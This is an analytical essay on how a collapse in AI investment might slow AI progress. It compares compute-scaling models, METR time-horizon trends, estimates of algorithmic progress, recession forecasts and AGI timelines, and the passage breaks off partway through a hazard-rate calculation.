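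Export rules could matter more than the bust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In a chip glut, Nvidia would have more reason to press for permission to sell to China. Chatham House thinks Washington might instead impose new controls to limit its rivals' technological gains.

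### Government money as a substitute

American labs could also seek government funding. Chatham House notes that the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It expects a bust to push companies further towards military work, where funding is more reliable.

If yearly AI investment fell from $1 trillion to $500 billion, governments could hardly fill the gap, which would be about half the size of the US defence budget. Keeping the leading labs' research going would cost far less. If OpenAI still uses about half of its compute for research, that share costs roughly $25 billion a year at its 2026 spending, and would cost less if the price of renting compute fell.

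Congress could afford that even in a recession, but it might not want to. Governments cut their support for AI research in both AI winters, and voters who had just lost savings in a crash might object to rescuing the companies they blamed for it. Military rivalry with China is the most likely reason Congress would decide differently this time. The money would then probably come with conditions, and some of the compute would go to weapons and intelligence work instead of general research.

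## How slower growth in computing power would affect AI capability

If companies halved their spending on AI hardware, the world's computing power would grow by about a third in a year instead of more than tripling. How much that would slow AI progress depends on how labs turn compute into better models, which researchers have modelled in two very different ways. In one model, the pace of progress is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so a lasting bust would slow progress to about a quarter of its usual pace. In the other, the pace depends on how much compute a lab has, so a lab that stopped buying chips would keep improving its models.

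### Measuring capability in hours of work

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a stated reliability. It gives the model tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, because the model usually works several times faster than a person.

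METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against overinterpreting time horizons. The tasks are self-contained and easy to score, unlike most paid work, and the people METR timed knew less about each task than an experienced employee would. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a full day of an employee's work.

### From compute to time horizon

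In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker begin with two trends. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, which covers training and experiments but not inference, also grew at a roughly constant rate. Two equations connect them:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

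C is the compute that trains a model, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and A is the efficiency of their methods. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

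The main result follows in three steps. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so quadrupling counts as exactly twice as much growth as doubling.

1. Doubling A lengthens the time horizon as much as doubling C does. The horizon's growth rate is therefore the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by a sensitivity, γ.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E stayed fixed, A would keep rising, and each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last. A lab has to keep increasing E to keep A growing steadily, and the growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
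3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. This gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Doubling all research compute lengthens it by about 85%, once the added compute has had time to produce better methods. The horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

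### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The proportional rule works only if γ stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods, so any difference in time horizon should come from compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a constant γ would appear as a straight line.

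The researchers had 30 data points, most of them horizons inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The line levelled off slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size was different for each one. When the researchers replaced each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have trained it equally well, the R² rose to 0.949.

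The results for Llama and Qwen are reasonable support for the first equation over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, though they come from only two families of models. They didn't test the second equation, in which methods improve only as fast as experimental compute grows, and which matters more in a bust. That equation rests on a standard economic model of how researchers find ideas, and on the fact that compute and time horizon happened to grow steadily over the same years.

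### The projection under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

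The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach that level later, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow years. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is only about two years, but it grows to seven if the slight levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real and extra compute helps less and less.

These dates are for a planned slowdown at a company that still expects to grow. A crash could come before 2028 and cut growth much more suddenly. But compute might recover within a few years, whereas the projection assumes slow growth continues indefinitely.

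### Applying the rule to a bust

Suppose the seven-month doubling of time horizon went with compute growth of 3.3-fold a year. If compute grew by only a third a year, its logarithmic growth rate would be about a quarter as high, and the horizon would double about every 29 months. But progress has sped up since the years in which the seven-month trend began. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives faster doublings for more recent periods, and the rule scales each of them in the same way:

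| Period | Measured doubling time | Doubling time if compute grows by a third a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 29 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 18 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 12 months |

The recent figures are less certain because they come from fewer models, and METR's earlier set of tasks gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The tests are also too easy for the best models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*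 (2026).

The speed-up fits poorly with the proportional rule, which assumes that the horizon and compute both grow steadily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Labs train these models to work through problems step by step using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Labs could expand this training very quickly because it initially used a tiny share of their compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share.

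If that is right, part of the recent pace came from a one-off gain that would have faded even without a crash, and the 29-month figure is the better guide. But the gains had not visibly faded by November 2026, so a doubling time of about 18 months seems at least as reasonable.

The rule also exaggerates how quickly a sudden bust would slow progress. It gives the rate at which growth eventually settles. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore the time this takes because, while compute is growing fast, methods adjust within months. In a bust, compute would no longer be growing fast, so the adjustment would take years. If λ and β both equal 1, methods gain the same amount from each unit of experimental compute, and a lab would still have nearly as much experimental compute as it needed to keep discoveries coming at their earlier rate. Starting from a seven-month doubling, the slowdown would look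 like this:

| Time after growth in compute falls to a third a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| First year | 14 months |
| Second year | 19 months |
| Third year | 22 months |
| Eventually | 29 months |

After two years, capability would be about 14 months behind its old trend. If compute then returned to its earlier growth rate, the delay would still rise to about 18 months, because labs would lack the discoveries from experiments they had been unable to run. The delay would end up shorter only if compute grew faster than before to make up for the slowdown.

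The equations apply to a lab's own research compute, which could grow faster or slower than the world's total. If research compute shrank, the rule would imply a shorter time horizon, which makes no sense for a lab that still has its old models. It is more sensible to assume that the lab would stop training larger models for a while and improve only through better methods.

### A model in which the amount of compute sets the pace

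The economist Li Gan built a model for a different purpose, to find out how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability runs on a scale from 0 to 1. AI at 0 can automate machine-learning engineering, and AI at 1 outperforms human scientists in every field. Progress along the scale follows this equation:

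pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

The exponent, or elasticity, of one half means that a lab needs four times as much research compute to progress twice as fast. Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better AI helps researchers more, and that compute doubles every six months. Gan sets the remaining values so that going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

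Suppose research compute stays flat for two years instead of doubling every six months. At the end of that time, a lab has one-sixteenth of the compute it would have had. The square root of a sixteenth is a quarter, so research at a given level of capability moves at a quarter of the pace it would otherwise have reached. That is a large loss, but progress never stops, and it speeds up as the models get better. Putting other paths for compute into Gan's equation gives these times for the whole passage:

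| Research compute | Time from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Grows by a third a year | 27 months |
| Stays flat | 32 months |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 45 months |

If computing power grew by a third each year instead of quadrupling, 18 months of progress would take about seven years under the proportional rule. In Gan's model, the same slowdown adds nine months.

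Gan assumed the elasticity instead of estimating it, and the results are sensitive to it. With an elasticity of 0.8, and everything else reset so that full speed still takes 18 months, flat compute would stretch the passage to 46 months instead of 32. The 18-month starting point is also a judgement from a scenario. The table is useful for comparing the effects of different cuts, but not for predicting a date.

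### Why the two models disagree

In both models, more compute makes research faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also assume that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a lab's percentage gains shrink every year if its compute stays flat. Gan leaves out this difficulty, or assumes that AI's growing usefulness to researchers more than makes up for it, so progress accelerates even with flat compute.

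The record before about 2024 fits the proportional rule better, because the time horizon's doubling time stayed roughly steady at seven months while compute grew 3.3-fold a year. If the amount of compute alone had set the pace, with an elasticity of one half and constant productivity, progress would have sped up about 1.8-fold each year, and the doubling time would have fallen to less than a month after four years. New ideas must have become harder to find, quickly enough to offset most of the benefit of larger compute budgets.

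However, Gan's equation begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and no model before 2024 came close to that. Both descriptions could be right for different periods. In that case, a crash before AI did most of the work of AI research would delay AI much more than a later one.

### How much progress comes from better methods

The effect of a bust also depends on how much labs can improve their models without larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

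By public estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used at most about five times as much training compute. If training compute had grown 3.3-fold a year over those four years, it would have increased more than a hundredfold.

The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training on text. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the very largest Claude models may have used more.

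Even a lab that had lost most of its funding in a bust could afford several training runs of this size a year. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $200 million. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because labs run many experiments to find methods that let a final training run use less compute. If training compute grew slowly while total research compute grew fast, most of the growth must have gone to experiments and other research. A bust would cut this work, and in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equations, all algorithmic progress comes from experiments.

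Outside estimates of how fast labs' methods become more efficient vary widely. An older study by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) put the yearly gain at about threefold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher range.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
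|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | First-stage training on text, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | About 3.5-fold (95% range: 2 to 37) | Time horizon, including later stages of training |
| Epoch AI | About 6-fold | Performance across many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a level that another model has already reached, 2023 to 2025 |

A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong objected that its highest estimate depends on two or three models, Llama 3.1-405B and versions of Grok, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models matched them with less compute partly because those methods were so inefficient. The reader expected that excluding these models would bring the result close to earlier estimates.

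In a bust, even if the best models stopped improving, labs behind the frontier could keep improving for some time by copying what the leaders had already found, and customers would see prices fall. In Gan's model, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close the gap, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

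### Whether better methods need more compute

A spending bust would do little to slow AI if labs could keep making threefold or sixfold gains with the chips they already had. But those gains may depend on the growth in compute that accompanied them.

Many improvements help large models much more than small ones. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. In his hypothetical figures, the method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that discovered the method but couldn't afford larger runs would get only the smaller gain.

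*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in training budgets may account for most of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency. Earlier studies tracked efficiency against calendar time, but budgets were rising exponentially over the same years, so the apparent yearly gain may reflect that steady growth more than a steady flow of discoveries. The estimate also depends heavily on which older model a researcher chooses for comparison, and progress can appear to be anything from zero to unlimited.

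For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the estimates for large models, which fits the argument that many methods help only at large scale. However, the experiment covered only published methods and fairly easy tests, so it probably misses some of what labs have learned in private.

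Data accounts for a large share of the gains, and a lab can reuse good data for years at no extra cost, even in a bust. But making more data often requires compute to generate or filter text, or skilled people whom the lab must pay, and a lab short of money might cut both.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates measured progress but thinks the effect is small, because labs probably compare models only a few months or a year apart. In his hypothetical example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. If the lab had used the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute, the gain might still have been 2.5-fold, most of the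 measured improvement.

Davidson's argument is persuasive for a bust of one or two years, and makes a complete halt in progress unlikely over that period. A method that a lab finds this year loses little of its value if compute stays flat until next year. Over a five-year bust, though, the lab would also miss methods that only work at scales it never reached. Davidson doesn't know how labs measure their progress, and asks them to publish data that would show how much of it remains when training compute is held fixed.

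### When AI does the research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that progress in methods depends only on experimental compute. Their equation leaves out researchers, both human and AI, so a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips for their experiments. They acknowledge that their assumptions rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Their forecasts would stop applying if one began.

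An appendix relaxes the assumption by adding human researchers. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in finding new methods, and OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. In a crash, labs would probably stop hiring as well.

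AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human researchers. With the appendix's values, a lab whose compute had grown 3.3-fold a year but now grew by only a third a year could eventually keep its models' time horizon on trend if its effective research labour grew about tenfold every year. No lab could hire people at that rate. But in 2024 and 2025 a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI output as it had a year earlier, so tenfold yearly growth in AI labour is conceivable even on a flat budget. That growth would last only as long as the price of AI output kept falling that fast, which depends on better methods and chips.

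The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

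METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration within a year. A shortage of compute is the bottleneck that matters most here, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

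Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. A lab whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips for their experiments, and the extra chips would speed up research too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

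After accounting for the likely growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's point about training compute doesn't address this estimate, because experiments and final training runs use compute separately.

The exponent on compute, 0.45, is close to the 0.5 that Gan assumes. If a lab lost half of its research compute and nothing else changed, software progress would slow to about 73% of its earlier pace. If AI had meanwhile doubled the lab's effective research labour, progress would be about 7% faster than before the cut. Tadepalli concludes that legal limits on research compute would be an effective way to slow AI. A bust would also slow AI by reducing research compute, but AI assistance could offset much of the slowdown at a lab that already relied on it.

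However, a lab with half as much compute would have to split it between experiments and the AI systems that design them, so it would probably not get the full doubling of labour. The formula also applies only to a short period, because it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Over a longer period, that difficulty determines whether AI could make up for a lack of new chips. Davidson measures this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Better software lets the same chips supply more AI research labour. If doubling that labour leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency, r is above 1 and progress accelerates without new hardware. If it leads to less than one, each round of improvement is weaker than the last and the process fades.

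The values in the appendix by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fall short of this threshold of 1. With those values, each doubling of AI labour would lead to about 0.64 (0.95 × 0.67) further doublings of efficiency, then 0.41, and so on. But the product would pass 1 if methods responded about 1.6 times as strongly to research effort, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than that. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show whether AI's improvements to its own software would fully offset the effect of a long bust on AI progress or only reduce it.

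AI would also have to do the parts of research that are hardest to automate. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But that task has a clear score, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

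Work inside the labs also looks harder for AI than one would expect from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real projects at OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's tests. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI speeds up programming but people still have to choose which experiments are worth running, a shortage of compute would make those choices more important, because each poor choice would waste a larger share of a lab's compute. The supply of people who can make those choices would still limit research, and labs would have less money to hire them.

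## What surveys and forecasters say about which comes first

Economists often forecast recessions, and AI researchers and forecasters often predict when very capable AI will arrive, but few people have asked how likely one is to come before the other. Both kinds of forecast call for caution, for different reasons. Economists have a long record, but it is worst when accuracy matters most, while forecasters of very capable AI have almost no record because it hasn't arrived yet.

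### Recession forecasts at the end of 2026

Few economists expect a US recession soon. The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business survey a panel of macroeconomists every few months. In late November 2026, the panellists most often said the next recession would start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). They thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. The panel is small, with 47 responses in June, according to the Kent Clark Center (2026), which publishes the results.

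The answer about dates is less optimistic than it looks. In its March round, the Kent Clark Center asked panellists how likely the next recession was to start in each of several periods, and an open-ended period such as "2029 or later" will naturally get a large share of the probability. US recessions have begun about once every seven years since 1946. Based on that rate alone, the next one would have a 73% chance of starting in 2029 or later.

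The answer about causes covers what might bring on a recession if one comes, but not how likely an AI bust is. The possible causes also overlap. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500's value, depending on the definition, so a collapse in AI spending and a stock-market crash could be the same event. Econbrowser adds that hyperscalers plan to raise their capital expenditure $500 billion above the 2026 level, and that lenders and investors may not sustain this.

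Other forecasters estimate the chance of a downturn in the near future. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) asked 32 forecasters how likely GDP was to fall in each coming quarter. Pringle reports a New York Fed estimate based on the gap between interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. EconomicGreenfield (2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 68 economists, and My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market's 'Great Freeze'* (2026) reports one by the finance website Bankrate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) gives the early November odds on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money.

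| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, third quarter of 2026 | GDP falls in the last quarter of 2026 | 20.0% |
| Professional forecasters, third quarter of 2026 | GDP falls in the third quarter of 2027 | 20.8% |
| New York Fed, November 2026 | A recession before October 2027 | 12.4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* survey, April 2026 | A recession within 12 months | 33% |
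| Bankrate survey for 2026 | A recession during 2026 | 28% |
| Kalshi, 8 November 2026 | A recession during 2026 | Nearly 0% |

These figures measure different things, because GDP can fall in one quarter without a recession. The professional forecasters put the risk of a fall in GDP at 20% to 22% for each of the four quarters up to the third quarter of 2027. If the quarters were independent, GDP would have a 61% chance of falling in at least one of them. If the same bad scenario accounted for the risk in all four, the chance would be about 22%.

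The answers behind the *Wall Street Journal* average ranged from 1% to 85%. The average had been 27% in January, before the war with Iran. Kalshi's price was for a year with less than two months left, after three quarters of growth, so it gives no information about 2027. In November the professional forecasters still expected growth to continue and saw little chance of a quarter in which GDP fell (Chinn, 2026, *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*).

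Worry about AI has nevertheless grown quickly. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents called AI a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The National Association for Business Economics' *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), a September poll of 151 members, also found economists paying more attention to the risks of financing AI infrastructure. These answers are compatible with the low odds in the table, because someone can call a risk significant and still think it has only a 10% chance of happening.

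### The record of recession forecasts

The best-known recent forecasting failure is the US recession predicted for 2023, which did not happen. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a recession within a year at 63% on average. Bankrate's average once reached 65%. In December 2023, the Associated Press' *Wide-ranging survey of 38 business economists* (2023) found that more than three-quarters of respondents thought the country could avoid a recession in the following year too.

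One miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, because an event with a 63% chance fails to happen 37% of the time. Surveying dozens of economists doesn't provide dozens of independent tests, since they study the same data and read one another's work.

Forecasters more often make the opposite mistake and fail to predict a recession. FXStreet's *The sobering record of real GDP forecasts during recessions* (2022) describes an IMF paper which found that both private and official forecasters do badly at the start of recessions. In the United States, professional forecasters have tended to make large errors during recessions even when forecasting one quarter ahead. A low forecast probability of recession in 2027 is therefore only mildly reassuring.

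More recent forecasts have held up reasonably well. In November 2025 the Philadelphia Fed (2025) reported forecasts that put the risk of a fall in GDP at about 25% for each of the first three quarters of 2026. GDP grew in all three. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) lists growth at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third, after a revision. If the three risks were independent, there was a 42% chance that GDP would not fall in any of the quarters, so the forecasters may have estimated the risk correctly.

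The outlook can also change within weeks. The Atlanta Fed's running estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2026 fell from 3.7% in early November to 1.6% on 8 December. Because forecasts are this unreliable, the past frequency of recessions is about the best starting point for predictions more than a year ahead.

### When forecasters expect very capable AI

Forecasts of AI differ partly because they are about different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main ones for RAND, a research organisation. The table adds the AI Futures Project's model from late 2025:

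| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI meets a fixed list of criteria for general intelligence | About 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AI fully automates coding | Early 2030s |

The researchers' dates moved a long way in one year. In the previous survey, the median was 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2164 for machines that can do every occupation. The 2023 survey came before reasoning models and before AI agents could do hours of programming on their own, so the same researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

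The leaders of some frontier labs expect AGI within one to four years. Anthropic's executives have predicted AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by "late 2026 or early 2027". In *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, editor of the news site Transformer, expected such systems to arrive, but later, because too many technical problems remained.

A takeoff could begin before any of the broader events in the table, because AI doesn't need to do plumbing or nursing to speed up AI research. The automation of coding is the closest match, but takeoff could come some time after it, because even an AI that programs perfectly might be poor at choosing which experiments to run.

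### How far to trust the AI dates

Sarma and colleagues conclude that AI forecasting is still immature. Meteorologists can count how often it rained after they gave a 30% chance of rain, but AGI forecasters have no comparable set of past cases to test themselves against. The benchmarks they rely on often become too easy within two years of release, and nobody independent has validated the most influential models.

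Wording alone can move an answer by 10 to 15 years. The 69-year gap between the two dates in the researchers' survey is harder to explain, because a machine that outperforms people at every task should also be able to do every job. People may imagine a list of tasks and a whole profession differently. That is likelier than the explanation in the RAND review, which language models mostly drafted and human researchers revised. The review says full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

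Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and RAND treats this shared shift as a stronger signal than any one of them. But these sources are less independent than this implies, because everyone involved has watched the same AI models come out.

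RAND has more confidence in trends in computing power and investment, which it thinks can help predict the near future. A spending bust would break these trends, so anyone who extends them to forecast a date is assuming that investment will continue. Other forecasters may already have allowed for a crash, and adding a further delay to their dates would count that risk twice. RAND recommends asking how the dates would change under different levels of investment, which would remove this ambiguity.

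### Forecasts that consider a crash and AI together

In 2023 two forecasters estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and got 0.4%. One step was avoiding a severe depression that derailed AI. They put the chance of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years, and assumed that about half of such depressions would derail AI, which left a 95% chance of avoiding one that did.

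Critics replied that the forecasters had not properly imagined a world on its way to such AI. In that world, AI would already be doing a lot of valuable work by the 2030s, so a depression should be much less likely than in the past. Investors might also keep funding AI even while cutting everything else. One critic pointed out that past financial crises had no visible effect on the size of AI models, the number of patent applications or the strength of chess programs, and thought that perhaps one crisis in ten would derail AI, rather than one in two.

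One of the forecasters agreed that AI would be increasingly useful by 2030 and 2035, but expected it to speed up progress only about as much as better computer tools already do. He also argued that nobody could count on AGI to help build the chip factories and power plants needed to create the first AGI. Neither point shows that depressions would stay as likely as the forecasters assumed, but removing the risk of depression altogether would raise their final estimate only from 0.4% to 0.42%.

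A more serious problem with treating a depression as a step that AI must pass is that a depression might delay AI by three years without preventing it. Whether AI then arrived by 2043 would depend on how close it was before the depression. The estimate also covers only severe depressions. A spending bust confined to AI companies would be far more common and could be worse for AI.

Todd and the reader who questioned him focused on such a bust. The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple had more than $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it, so a shortage of investors would hardly have held back its phones. Neither said how likely a crash was or how long the delay would last.

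Others expect a crash to have only a modest effect. One estimate from around the start of 2026 was that labs in 2031 would train models with 200 to 400 times as much compute as the best models in use at the time of the estimate, which had needed roughly the hardware of 2024. A burst bubble might cut that to as little as a third. At the growth rate the estimate implies, this would delay labs by about 15 to 17 months.

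That estimate assumes that at least one company survives with $40 billion to $80 billion of yearly revenue, and that it can buy data-centre sites and hire researchers from companies that fail. Google could easily do so, and Anthropic's revenue had reached the lower end of that range by May 2026. But an AI company's revenue might also fall in a bust.

### Predictions for 2026 against events

In January 2026 Jasper Jackson, managing editor of Transformer, predicted that the AI bubble would deflate or pop that year. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualised revenue. Jackson also cited the consultancy Bain's estimate that AI companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for their expected computing use, and would fall $800 billion short. He thought transformative AI might well come, but not before investors lost patience.

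In the same article, Hashim predicted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI would keep soaring and that by the end of the year nobody would still be talking about an AI slowdown.

| Prediction | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| The bubble deflates or pops | AI shares fell sharply in October and November, but there was no collapse |
| The damage spreads well beyond technology | The US economy kept growing and unemployment stayed near 4% |
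| The labs' valuations keep rising | Anthropic's reached $380 billion in February, about six times its level of March 2025 |
| Talk of a slowdown ends | Time horizons grew faster than before, though some people still expect a slowdown |

Jackson could be called right if "deflate" refers to share prices, but was wrong if it refers to spending. On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite was below its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026), although the broader S&P 500 had been up 7% for the year two days earlier, according to Pringle. Spending on data centres roughly doubled.

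Between 13 October and 20 November, traders on Kalshi cut their estimate of the chance that the S&P 500 would pass 8,000 points in 2026 from 72% to 6%.

Another forecaster tied the timing of a crash to technical progress, and in October 2025 expected the bubble to burst once the time horizon of the best models went back to doubling every seven months. METR's figures for 2026 showed it doubling every three to four months, and AI shares fell anyway. The prediction doesn't rule out other causes of a crash, and the fall in shares shows how easily one can have a different cause.

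### Combining the two forecasts

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Twelve US recessions have begun in the 80 years since 1946, which gives a hazard rate of 15% a year. Takeoff has never happened, so any rate for it is an assumption. A rate of 10% a year gives an even chance of takeoff by late 2033, which fits many of the forecasts above.

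If both rates stay constant and neither event affects the other, the chance that a recession comes first is its share of the combined rate:

15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 60%

The chance that neither happens within five years is:

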